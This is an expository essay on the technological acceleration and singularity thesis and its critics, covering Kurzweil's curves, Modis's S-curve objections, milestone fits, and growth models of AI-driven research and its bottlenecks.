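# Technological acceleration and the critique of digital-utopian hype

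## What the acceleration thesis claims and what its critics dispute

The acceleration thesis is the claim that technological change is speeding up and will lead, in the foreseeable future, to transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its best-known version is the prediction of a "singularity", a point after which machine-driven change becomes too fast or too strange for people to foresee. The thesis belongs to futurology, the practice of describing and forecasting the long-run future of society and technology. Critics also use "futurology" as a disparaging term for promotion disguised as forecasting. Some critics doubt the curves behind the forecasts, some doubt that intelligent machines would change society quickly, and others think the forecasts are wishful thinking or marketing.

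### From coal to computers

The American historian Henry Adams set out an early version of the idea in *A Law of Acceleration* (1904). He measured progress by world coal output, which had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked that rate against the power of ocean steamers. Halving the 1905 figure of 30,000 horsepower once per decade gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He had no statistics for the eighteenth century, so he proposed a doubling time of fifty or perhaps twenty-five years, remarking that the period "matters little until the acceleration itself is admitted". He concluded that if the pace since 1800 held, Americans in 2000 would have "unlimited power" at their command. Much later writing also draws a conclusion about human life in general from one well-measured series.

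The word "singularity" entered the discussion through the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial article for his friend and fellow mathematician, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later authors often quote the sentence as von Neumann's, but the wording is Ulam's. On the next page, Ulam praises von Neumann's forecasts of the war and adds that von Neumann's fear of another calamity soon after it proved wrong.

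The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for acceleration in his often-quoted article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more likely than not that people would build one within the twentieth century, and guessed that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He was wrong about the date, but today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks.

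The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used the word "singularity" for the change that superhuman intelligence would bring. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) predicted that humanity would have the means to create such intelligence within thirty years. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. His main evidence was the steady improvement of computer hardware.

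The inventor Ray Kurzweil then widened the claim from computers to history as a whole. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) argued that every evolutionary process, including technology, progresses exponentially, and that the twenty-first century would therefore see about twenty thousand years of progress at the rate of 2001. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) described the Singularity as a period of change so rapid and deep that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil expected that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse so well that judges cannot tell it from a person.

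### Three ideas under one word

By this time "singularity" had several meanings. Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine in the literature and found three main groups. These match the three "schools" that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had distinguished in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI.

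Kurzweil's idea of accelerating change is that new technology speeds up the development of further technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The strong form of this claim adds that the curves are smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Good describes an intelligence explosion, in which machines that improve on human intelligence use that improvement to make further improvements. Vinge argues that there is a prediction horizon, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon, because people cannot foresee what minds smarter than their own will do, just as a weak chess player cannot predict where a champion will move.

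The three ideas support one another in their mild forms, but their strong forms, as Yudkowsky observed, tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's hardware curve through the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 is claiming to see past the prediction horizon. They are also assuming that superhuman machines would do research no faster than people, which an intelligence explosion rules out. So evidence for one idea is not evidence for the others. A long record of falling computing costs is relevant to accelerating change, but it does not show whether an AI system could redesign itself.

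Kurzweil combines the ideas but holds that looking beyond the Singularity is "difficult, although not impossible", and he stresses that the growth rates, though enormous, stay finite. Sandberg regrets that the word "singularity" has led some people to dismiss the whole subject as unphysical because they assume it must involve a quantity that reaches infinity. Most versions don't involve an infinite quantity.

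### Three kinds of growth

Whether a formula reaches infinity depends on the kind of growth it describes. In exponential growth, a quantity increases by a constant proportion per unit of time, so its doubling time stays the same. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double in number every few days. The lake's owner sees no danger when they cover just under 1 percent of the surface, but seven more doublings, a 128-fold increase, cover all of it.

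Logistic growth looks exponential at first, then slows towards a ceiling, tracing an S-curve. On a pond with room for 1,000 lily pads, the pads would spread fastest when there were 500, and more and more slowly after that.

In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. If one doubling takes eight years, the next four, the next two and so on, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years, and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. No real quantity can do this, but a hyperbola may still describe growth before that date quite well. Sandberg suggests treating the infinite point as a sign that some other process must take over before then.

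Over a short stretch the three curves can look much alike, so the same data can support such different forecasts. The most quoted series is Moore's law, the observation by Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It describes what an industry has achieved and does not follow from any law of physics. Kurzweil himself expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide.

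### The thesis as a chain of five steps

Kurzweil presents his case as a long list of principles, and other proponents stress different parts of it. Reduced to what the conclusion needs, the argument runs as follows:

1. Some measure of technology grows exponentially or faster.
2. The growth continues.
3. It yields human-level AI.
4. That AI speeds up further research.
5. Society changes quickly as a result.

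A chain of this kind is less likely to hold than any single step in it. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole chain about 33 percent. But the conclusion could still be true if the chain fails. Sandberg describes a model in which machine intelligence improves at a constant pace from a very low level. Observers notice little until the machines enter the narrow range of human ability, which they soon surpass. Showing that progress is linear therefore does not rule out dramatic change.

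Critics of the thesis's first step, the claim that technology has been accelerating so far, mostly dispute how progress is measured. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) replaces computing power with productivity, which covers innovations of every kind and weights them by economic importance. American productivity rose by 112 percent between 1950 and 1984 but by only 73 percent between 1985 and 2019, whereas an accelerating economy would have grown faster in the later period. This is strong evidence against the claim that technology as a whole is speeding up, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that computing is, which is all the path to AI requires.

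One criticism is that forecasters mistake a trend for a law. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes Kurzweil as offering an exponential trend as proof that the Singularity is "not just likely but inevitable", but no trend can prove that. Growth that follows an S-curve and eventually levels off also looks exponential at first. Adams saw this difficulty in 1904, when he wrote that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, "it must reach its limits of growth". In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), Korotayev fitted a hyperbola to a list of historical milestones that Kurzweil had used, found that it reached infinity in 2029, and took that date as roughly the point where change begins to slow.

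Kurzweil grants that any single technology reaches a limit, but argues that another then replaces it. He counts integrated circuits as the fifth technology to sustain the growth of computing. The four earlier transitions are some evidence that a fifth will come, but they do not guarantee it. Predictions of a limit can also be premature. Adams recalled that two generations, including John Stuart Mill, had expected growth to settle into a stationary state, yet coal output had kept doubling.

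**From computing power to intelligence.** More transistors do not produce a mind without the right software. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop expected computers to match the brain's hardware in ten to forty years. He also cited a minority view that computers might fall short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If the minority was right, he wrote, or if the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose were right to deny that computation could produce a mind, the singularity might never come.

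Another complaint is that the goal is too vague. The philosopher David Chalmers has restated Good's argument as a series of steps from AI, which is at the human level, to "AI+", which exceeds it, and then to "AI++", which greatly exceeds it. Massimo Pigliucci, also a philosopher, heard Chalmers present this in a talk and objected, in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, that Chalmers would not define any of the three terms. The argument may still be correct, but without definitions two people can look at the same machine and disagree about whether a step has already happened. Forecasters who name a particular test or task avoid much of this problem.

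In recursive self-improvement, AI speeds up AI research by building better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. According to Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, people now often use "singularity" for this process alone. His own version is cautious. It holds only if nothing gets in the way, and by "before too long" he means within centuries. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* breaks the process into separate loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip manufacture. The software loop has the shortest delays, because training a new model takes less time than building a factory.

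The usual objection is that discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. *Halfway to the Singularity* states that acceleration requires capabilities to grow faster than the difficulties do. In the growth models Sandberg surveyed, even slightly increasing returns tend to produce explosive growth, so a small error about how quickly research gets harder can change a forecast from steady progress to runaway growth, or the reverse.

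An invention changes little until people use it. Diffusion, the spread of a technology into use along with the organisational changes this requires, has often taken decades, and "AI as Normal Technology" predicts the same for AI. Vinge conceded that without superhuman intelligence the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He assumed that superhuman minds would remove this bottleneck, but the paper places it in institutions, law and habit, which do not automatically change faster when machines get cleverer.

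Some criticism does not dispute any of the five steps. The rhetorician Dale Carrico, for example, reads such forecasts as expressions of a wish. If he is right, that explains why people find the argument attractive and is a reason to check it more carefully, but each step could still be true.

### Predictions about machines and predictions about society

The first four steps concern what machines can do, and the fifth concerns how people live. Kurzweil's date for the Turing test is a capability prediction, a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do, and judges can settle it by running the test. His claim that the Singularity will transform everything from business models to death is a social prediction, a forecast of what society will look like as a result. Checking it would require looking at firms, hospitals and death rates, then working out how much of any change was due to AI.

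A prediction about what AI can do may prove right even if a prediction about its social effects proves wrong. In 1997, five years after Garry Kasparov had scorned computer chess, a computer beat him. That settled a question about capability but provided almost no evidence about employment. Many forecasts combine the two kinds of claim. "AI will replace programmers" assumes both that AI systems can write the software and that employers will respond by hiring fewer people, when they might instead order more software. A forecaster with a good record on capability therefore deserves only limited trust on social effects. Anyone who takes the prediction horizon literally should give up detailed social predictions altogether, at least for the period after superhuman AI.

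The same distinction helps with two words that critics often use. Digital utopianism is the belief that computing and networks will by themselves bring freedom, plenty or an end to politics. A person can believe in acceleration without sharing these social predictions. Vinge, for example, thought the era after the singularity might be "pretty bad" and listed human extinction among the possibilities. Hype means claims about a technology that exceed the evidence and help to attract money, attention or support. Kurzweil opened his 2001 essay by promising readers $40 trillion for reading and understanding it, and insisted that he was serious. The promise was plainly meant to attract attention, but to show that it was hype, a critic would also have to show that it exceeded the evidence.

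As of December 2026, AI systems complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, and do a growing share of the research used to develop their successors. Vinge's window closes in four years, and Kurzweil's deadline for the Turing test is three years away. Doubts about whether machines can do demanding intellectual work are now much less convincing. There is still dispute over how far AI can accelerate AI research and how fast the rest of society will follow.

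## Curves fitted to the history of technology

Kurzweil's case that technology grows exponentially, and will keep doing so, rests on two sets of curves. One set plots the measurable price of computing, and the other plots turning points in cosmic and human history that someone first has to choose. Both sets fit the past well, but people disagree about how reliably a good fit predicts the future.

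### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil explains the law of accelerating returns with two feedback loops. First, people use each generation of tools to build the next, as when engineers design new computers on existing ones. Second, as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people spend more on developing it, which raises the growth rate. He calls the result "double" exponential growth.

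He puts this into a small model. Computing power per dollar, V, is proportional to W, the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V multiplied by N, the amount spent on computing. If N is constant, knowledge grows in proportion to itself, and so exponentially. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate keeps rising. The model assumes that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, so it leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder.

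Kurzweil plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation, using 49 well-known calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines use five kinds of hardware: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and about every year by 2001. His fitted formula for calculations per second per $1,000 is 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11). The exponent of 10 is −5 for 1900, 9.4 for 2000 and about 16 for 2023.

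To get dates from the curve, Kurzweil estimated the brain's capacity. He assumed a hundred billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023 and the equivalent of all human brains in about 2049. He points out that an error of a factor of 100 in the estimate moves the date by only about six years. That is correct if calculations per second are the right measure, and Kurzweil agrees that hardware is not enough without the software.

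*Machines of Loving Grace* reports that the two dates Kurzweil has since repeated most often are 2029, when he predicts AI will be able to do everything a human can, and 2045, when he predicts people will have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with it. His curve never becomes infinite, so 2045 is only the year it reaches a height he considers great enough to call the "Singularity".

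The second set of curves covers far more time. Kurzweil plotted how long ago each major event happened against the time until the next one. The gap shrinks from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. With both axes on logarithmic scales, where each step multiplies by ten, the points fall near a straight line. He then combined fifteen lists, from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and got much the same line. He concluded that the acceleration does not depend on his own choice of events.

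### How late the curves separate

The three kinds of growth have simple formulas. Here x is the quantity, t is time and x₀ is the starting value.

| Growth | Formula | Speed of growth is proportional to |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | x = x₀ · 2^(t/T) | x |
| Logistic | x = K / (1 + A · 2^(−t/T)) | x and the remaining room, 1 − x/K |
| Hyperbolic | x = C / (t* − t) | x² |

T is the doubling time (for the logistic curve, only at the start), K is the ceiling, A equals K/x₀ − 1, C is a constant, and t* is the date when the hyperbola reaches infinity.

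The table compares a quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year, without limit, to two logistic curves that begin in almost the same way.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 24 |
| 7 | 128 | 114 | 56 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 91 |

At year 3 the highest and lowest figures differ by about 6 percent, which is less than the error in most historical data. A forecaster cannot yet tell whether the ceiling is 100, 1,000 or does not exist, even though the forecasts for year 10 differ by a factor of eleven. By year 5 the lowest curve has clearly separated from the exponential, but it is less than two years from its midpoint, after which growth slows.

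The example also shows why "it must be an S-curve" is a weaker objection than it sounds. If transformative AI required a level of 50, the exponential would reach it after 5.6 years and the S-curve with a ceiling of 100 after 6.6. If it required 200, that S-curve would never reach it. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the ceiling is above or below the required level, and early data provide almost no evidence about that.

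### Modis's case for S-curves

Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster whose data Kurzweil used, is the most persistent critic of Kurzweil's curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that every natural process that looks exponential is the early part of an S-curve. For example, an exponential fitted cumulative American oil production from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic curve did. The two curves diverged after that, when production had reached about 20 percent of its eventual ceiling.

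Modis also objects to Kurzweil's use of R-squared to judge a fit. R-squared measures correlation and equals 1 when two series move together perfectly. But a nearly vertical straight line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, and either would describe the other very badly. For American GDP, Modis instead used chi-squared, which adds up how far the curve misses each data point, so a lower score is better. The exponential scored 3,250 and the logistic 1,112. The logistic was guaranteed some advantage because it has an extra adjustable number and turns into an exponential when its ceiling is high enough, but a threefold difference is hard to explain by that alone.

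His third point concerns the "knee of the curve", the stage at which, according to Kurzweil, an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon afterwards explosive. An exponential has no knee, and where it seems to bend depends on the period plotted. The doubling series above seems to turn upwards around year 7 when plotted over ten years, and around year 17 when plotted over twenty. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line. People may well notice a technology only once it is big enough to affect them, but the growth rate is the same before and after.

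Modis's estimate of how much growth is left is less convincing. He calculates that an S-curve has diverged visibly from an exponential, by 15 percent, when it reaches about 13 percent of its ceiling. If Kurzweil's knee is that point, only about sevenfold growth remains. But this assumes that the curves are diverging now, and if they have not begun to, the ceiling could be at any height.

Fitted ceilings are also very unstable. Modis fitted a logistic to world population since the time of Christ and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, give or take 75 percent. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) used data since 1950 and got 9 billion people by 2040, with growth already slowing. In 2012 he put the ceiling for internet use outside the United States and the European Union at 33 percent of the population, but most of the world's people are now online. He had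 allowed for this by saying a new S-curve might start after a pause of about a decade, which nearly concedes Kurzweil's main reply.

### Whether S-curves stack

Kurzweil argues that engineers move to a new type of hardware as the old one reaches its limits, so the successive S-curves together form an exponential. He repeated this argument in a response printed with Modis's chapter, where he complained that Modis attacks a position he never held. The number of transistors on a chip tracks only one type of hardware, whereas calculations per second per dollar can be compared across all types, and he saw no slowdown in that measure.

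A series of S-curves can add up to exponential growth, but only under demanding conditions. In the example above, the first technology levels off near 100. To keep the total doubling every year, the second must have a ceiling of about 10,000 and take over by about year 7, and the third must have a ceiling of 1,000,000 and take over by about year 13. If each new technology added only another 100, the total would rise in a straight line. If the gains shrank from a hundredfold to tenfold to twofold, the combined curve would be one large S-curve. Modis gives historical examples of this last pattern. Chemists discovered the stable elements in four bursts over three centuries and Italy built its railways in three waves, and both processes came to an end.

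The record of computing partly supports Kurzweil, since the doubling time fell across the four changes of hardware. But the graph in his reply stops at 2008, so it cannot show whether the change he expected next, from flat chips to three-dimensional ones, kept up the pace. His formula requires the doubling time to keep falling, from a little over fourteen months in 2000 to between ten and eleven months in 2026, so steady exponential growth would be slower than he forecast.

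In his reply to Modis, Kurzweil also restricted the law to information technology and called GDP irrelevant. In 2001 he had applied it to "all of technology", and in 2005 he had included the size of the economy among the things that accelerate. The narrower law is easier to defend, but the milestone plots give it little support because they include milestones such as the domestication of fire and the steam engine, which are not information technology.

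### Who decides what counts as a milestone

Modis himself had compiled the best-documented version of those plots in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002). He combined thirteen lists of turning points and grouped the entries into 28 milestones, running from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He assumed that all 28 were equally important, and defined importance as the change a milestone brings multiplied by the time until the next one. The change each milestone brings is therefore a constant divided by the time until the next one, so any list whose milestones get closer together towards the present will show accelerating change.

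Modis fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to these values. With the exponential, the next milestones were due in about 2009, 2015 and 2018, and infinite change would follow in the early 2020s. With the logistic, the rate of change was already at its peak, and the next milestones were due in 2033 and 2078. Twenty years later he revisited the forecast, now giving the exponential's dates as 2008, 2015 and 2018. He had seen no milestone in any of those years and took this as confirmation of the logistic.

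In his 2025 paper, Modis revised his list to count the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone on a par with the internet. This is ten years earlier than the logistic date and fourteen years later than the exponential's original one. It comes 28 years after the internet, whereas the previous gap was about 45 years, so by his dates milestones were still getting closer together. He refitted the logistic and now expects the next milestone around 2050. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis 2026) still places the present near the peak. He had earlier admitted that the method's dates could easily be wrong by more than twenty years, so the arrival of AI in 2023 does not show which curve is right.

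The bigger difficulty is that a different list of milestones would have given a different verdict. Modis dates a combined milestone of "artificial intelligence, big data, social media" to 2023, although social media had spread widely more than a decade before. Someone who listed social media or the smartphone separately could say that the exponential's first prediction came true almost on time. The same problem arises with events since 2023, such as AI systems proving long-open mathematical conjectures in 2026. If that counts as a separate milestone, the latest gap is three years and history is accelerating sharply, but if it belongs to the 2023 milestone, the gap after 2023 hasn't ended yet. This can't be settled with Modis's formula, because it gives a milestone's size only once the next one has arrived.

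Modis tried to reduce the subjectivity. For the 2025 list he wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, though only a few scientists contributed, and he took 25 of his 128 entries from ChatGPT, then checked and edited them. But asking more people doesn't remove a bias they all share. People remember recent events better, and that alone could make milestones seem to crowd together near the present. Modis raised this doubt himself in 2012, after an acquaintance told him that Facebook was as important as the internet. He now answers that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten, and that the fit depends mostly on the six since the Renaissance. But the forecast then rests on about half a dozen points, and his answer doesn't address the possibility that people also overrate recent events.

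A count of innovations can even suggest that progress is slowing. In 2005 the physicist Jonathan Huebner took several thousand events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. The rate per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. Kurzweil, among others, objected that the list of events was arbitrary, which is fair but applies to his own lists too. Dividing by population is also questionable. Much of the population growth since 1873 took place in countries where few people had the schooling or money to do research, so the average could fall even if researchers were as inventive as ever. The total number of innovations, which matters more for how fast technology changes, can also rise while the rate per person falls. Huebner's figures are more relevant to whether each innovation now takes more effort.

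### Hyperbolas and their dates

Korotayev points out that the straight line in Kurzweil's milestone plot indicates hyperbolic growth, although Kurzweil calls it exponential. An exponential would curve on those axes. Following a method that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had used in 2003, Korotayev converted each gap between milestones into a rate and fitted y = 2.054/(2029 − t), where y is the number of milestones per year and t is the year. The fit had an R-squared of 0.999. The formula gives about one milestone per thousand years around the year 29 and about one per century around 1829, two centuries before it becomes infinite in 2029.

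Panov compiled his own list from mainly Russian sources, none of which Modis had used. It has 20 events to Modis's 27, and many of them differ. Korotayev nevertheless got nearly the same curve when he fitted Panov's list, with a singular date of 2027. He takes this as evidence of a real regularity in the history of life and civilisation, although he expects change to slow after that date.

The agreement between the lists shows that the pattern is not one author's whim, but it doesn't rule out a habit that authors share. If people in any period name turning points 8,000, 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 years before their own time, and keep halving the distance, their list will fit a hyperbola perfectly, with a singular date at the moment of writing. Korotayev's constant of about 2 corresponds to this kind of halving, and both lists date from shortly after 2000, less than thirty years before the singular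 dates he found. The high R-squared adds little evidence, since points that stretch from billions of years to decades will lie close to a line even if many of the gaps are wrong by half. Technology surely changes faster now than it did in the Stone Age, but the lists are too weak as evidence to date future turning points.

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), fitted a hyperbola to much better data. They calculated that if world population went on growing as it had for two thousand years, it would approach infinity on 13 November 2026, a date that has just arrived. The biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke and that the real margin of error was five and a half years either way. But the formula was serious. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end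 on Nov. 13, 2026*, compared it with the actual figures and found that it held until the 1990s, three decades after publication. It predicted that population would be doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

Von Foerster did not expect this to happen. According to Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, he thought social or biological limits would regulate population like a thermostat. Modis attributes the slowdown mainly to rising living standards, which gave people things they would rather do than have more children. No series of population counts, however long or accurate, could have shown that cause. The fitted curve gave a date for what would happen if the causes of growth stayed the same, which depended on families' decisions about having children.

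Curves for computing and AI, including recent ones for the length of task that AI systems can complete, have the same limitation. They help identify forecasts that ignore a steady trend, and over a few doublings they are often the best guide available. To forecast much further ahead, a forecaster needs to know what drives the growth: whether engineers will find new kinds of hardware in time, whether investors will keep paying for it, and how much of the research AI systems can take over.

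## Models in which research speeds up research

Good argued that better machines would design better machines, but whether that produces an explosion depends on how hard each further improvement is. If the next step takes twice as much work and the machines have become only 50 percent better at research, progress slows. Economists use a standard equation to model how research effort and difficulty together determine the pace of progress. Charles Jones published a well-known version in 1995, with human researchers in mind, and several groups have since applied it to AI.

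### One equation, two outcomes

The equation is:

growth rate of A = δ × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. If researchers duplicate one another's work, λ is lower. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find. If β is 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve.

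With a fixed number of human researchers, growth therefore keeps slowing. Steady exponential growth needs a research workforce that also grows exponentially, and technology then grows λ/β times as fast as the workforce.

If AI does all the research, and research effort S rises in proportion to the level of technology A, the growth rate is a constant times A^(λ−β). Growth then speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. In the table below, β is 1 and the first doubling takes one year.

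| λ | Change in growth rate with each doubling of A | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | rises 15% | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | none | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.7 | falls 19% | 6.5 years | 30 years |

When λ is 1.2, growth is hyperbolic and the formula reaches infinity after about 7.7 years, but there is no runaway growth when λ is 0.7, even though machines do all the research.

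A critic who shows that λ is below β has not shown that the speed-up would be small, because slowing growth can still be very fast. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that a single leading developer already has enough computing power to run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, assuming AI systems with expert-level ability that cost no more to run than today's. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. If S suddenly rose a thousandfold, progress would become about 126 times faster even with λ at 0.7. It would then slow with each doubling, but would not return to its old rate until technology had improved ten-million-fold. This calculation assumes the equation holds at such speeds, although economists have checked it only against growth of a few percent a year.

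### Eighteen times as many researchers

The best-known evidence on β is in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), who treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity and measured both for a range of industries, products and firms. Research effort rose substantially while productivity fell sharply. Doubling chip density at the pace of Moore's law now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in the semiconductor industry fell by about 6.8 percent a year.

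Critics of the acceleration thesis cite this result because it shows that even in the most successful technology of the age, each researcher achieves about 94 percent less than before. They expect the productivity of AI researchers to decline in the same way. Proponents cite it because chip density kept doubling anyway. Bloom and colleagues attribute exponential growth to increases in research effort that offset falling productivity. A company can copy an AI researcher much faster than a university can train a human one, so AI might supply such increases for a long time.

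The same figures also give a rough value for λ/β. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline for judging research, since chips had gone through about 25 doublings of density since the early 1970s. An 18-fold rise in effort is slightly more than four doublings, so each doubling of effort came with about six doublings of density. This puts λ/β near 6, far above the threshold of 1. But a denser chip doesn't do research, so the gains in density did not feed back into more research. The figure also overstates the researchers' contribution because the measure of effort, as Chan and colleagues point out, is research spending, which pays for equipment as well as people.

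### Chollet's case for linear progress

In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science has used exponentially growing resources to produce roughly linear results. The number of scientists grew about tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, and their computers improved exponentially. Yet he judged that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the previous fifty years.

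To explain this, Chollet simulated a scientific field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each makes the remaining discoveries that yield the most total impact within the same limit on effort. On average, the first researcher's discoveries had a total impact of 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246. Chollet concluded that impact declines exponentially. He then imagined an AI that uses each discovery to work faster on the next, while the impact of the discoveries declines in the same way. Its rate of progress falls towards zero unless someone keeps giving it exponentially more computing power.

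Chollet's simulation does not quite support that step. An exponential decline would have put the third researcher at about 120 points, half the score he reports. The AI's stagnation also follows from his assumptions. If every discovery is smaller than the last by a constant factor, total knowledge has a ceiling, and so does the speed the AI can gain from it. Chollet concedes that progress could look exponential at first if there are enough big discoveries to find. Chan and colleagues accept that computational and physical limits must eventually slow AI progress. As with the S-curves, they disagree about how high the ceiling is, and Chollet says he chose random values because he had no data.

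Another reply is that "linear" depends on the unit. Halving the computing power needed to run an AI researcher may be routine engineering, but it doubles the number a company can run. Twenty such improvements at a steady pace would look like linear progress to a historian of ideas, but would multiply the research workforce by about a million. Even if Chollet's impression of physics is right, it is weak evidence about λ and β for AI software.

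### When part of the work stays slow

In the models above, AI does all the research, but at first it would do only part of it. Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI does 80 days' worth of the work ten times faster. The project then takes 8 + 20 = 28 days, which is only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only five times faster.

In 2019, economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones published a growth model in which production consists of many tasks, each of which needs the others. As machines speed up some tasks, the slow ones account for a growing share of costs and eventually limit overall growth. According to Tadepalli (2026), who applies the model to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this is why the three economists stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

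The elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another, determines how tight the bottleneck is. At zero, research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In Tadepalli's model, if AI can do 80 percent of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, research output can rise fivefold at an elasticity of zero but about 62-fold at 0.61. Tadepalli allows for values from 0 to 0.83 but uses 0.61 as the main estimate, which comes from *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues.

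The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. At an elasticity of zero, it is fivefold when AI does 80 percent of tasks, tenfold at 90 percent and twentyfold at 95 percent. A bottleneck therefore holds growth down only if automation advances too slowly. According to Chan and colleagues, Tom Davidson, who studies the economics of AI progress, and three co-authors modelled software and hardware research together and found that automating both fast enough could in principle produce an explosion despite bottlenecks.

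World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* gives a low threshold of 13 percent of tasks, but that figure assumes that slow human tasks never hold back the fast ones. The article calls such bottlenecks important and cites work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which bottlenecks make AI-driven growth trail off.

Computing power for experiments may be a bottleneck too. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recounts that Davidson, in earlier work, used the term "software-only singularity" for hyperbolic growth driven by AI that improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips. Researchers must still test new ideas on those chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024 to estimate whether extra research labour can replace experiments. Two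 versions of their model gave opposite answers. If useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs, the data suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible. If small experiments are informative enough, it remains possible.

### Nordhaus's tests for the whole economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asked the substitution question about the economy as a whole. His model assumes that the number of workers is constant and that the technology in "information capital", such as computers and software, improves by 10 percent a year. If the elasticity of substitution between this capital and labour is above 1, firms rely more and more on information capital and economic growth accelerates. At an elasticity of 1.25, growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. If the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually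 make almost no difference, because people also need food, energy and other things that computers cannot replace.

This mechanism differs from Good's because growth accelerates even though innovation never speeds up, as the economist Robin Hanson points out in *Failed Singularity Model*. Nordhaus's tests, which he applied to American data up to about 2015, therefore examine whether information technology is taking over the economy. They provide little evidence on whether AI research can accelerate itself.

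| Sign of an approaching singularity | Result |
|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily (elasticity above 1) | Ambiguous: close to 1 |
| Productivity growth rises | Negative: it peaked in the 1950s |
| Capital receives a rising share of income | Positive: up by almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive, but slow |
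| Unmeasured computing gains raise productivity in other industries | Negative |

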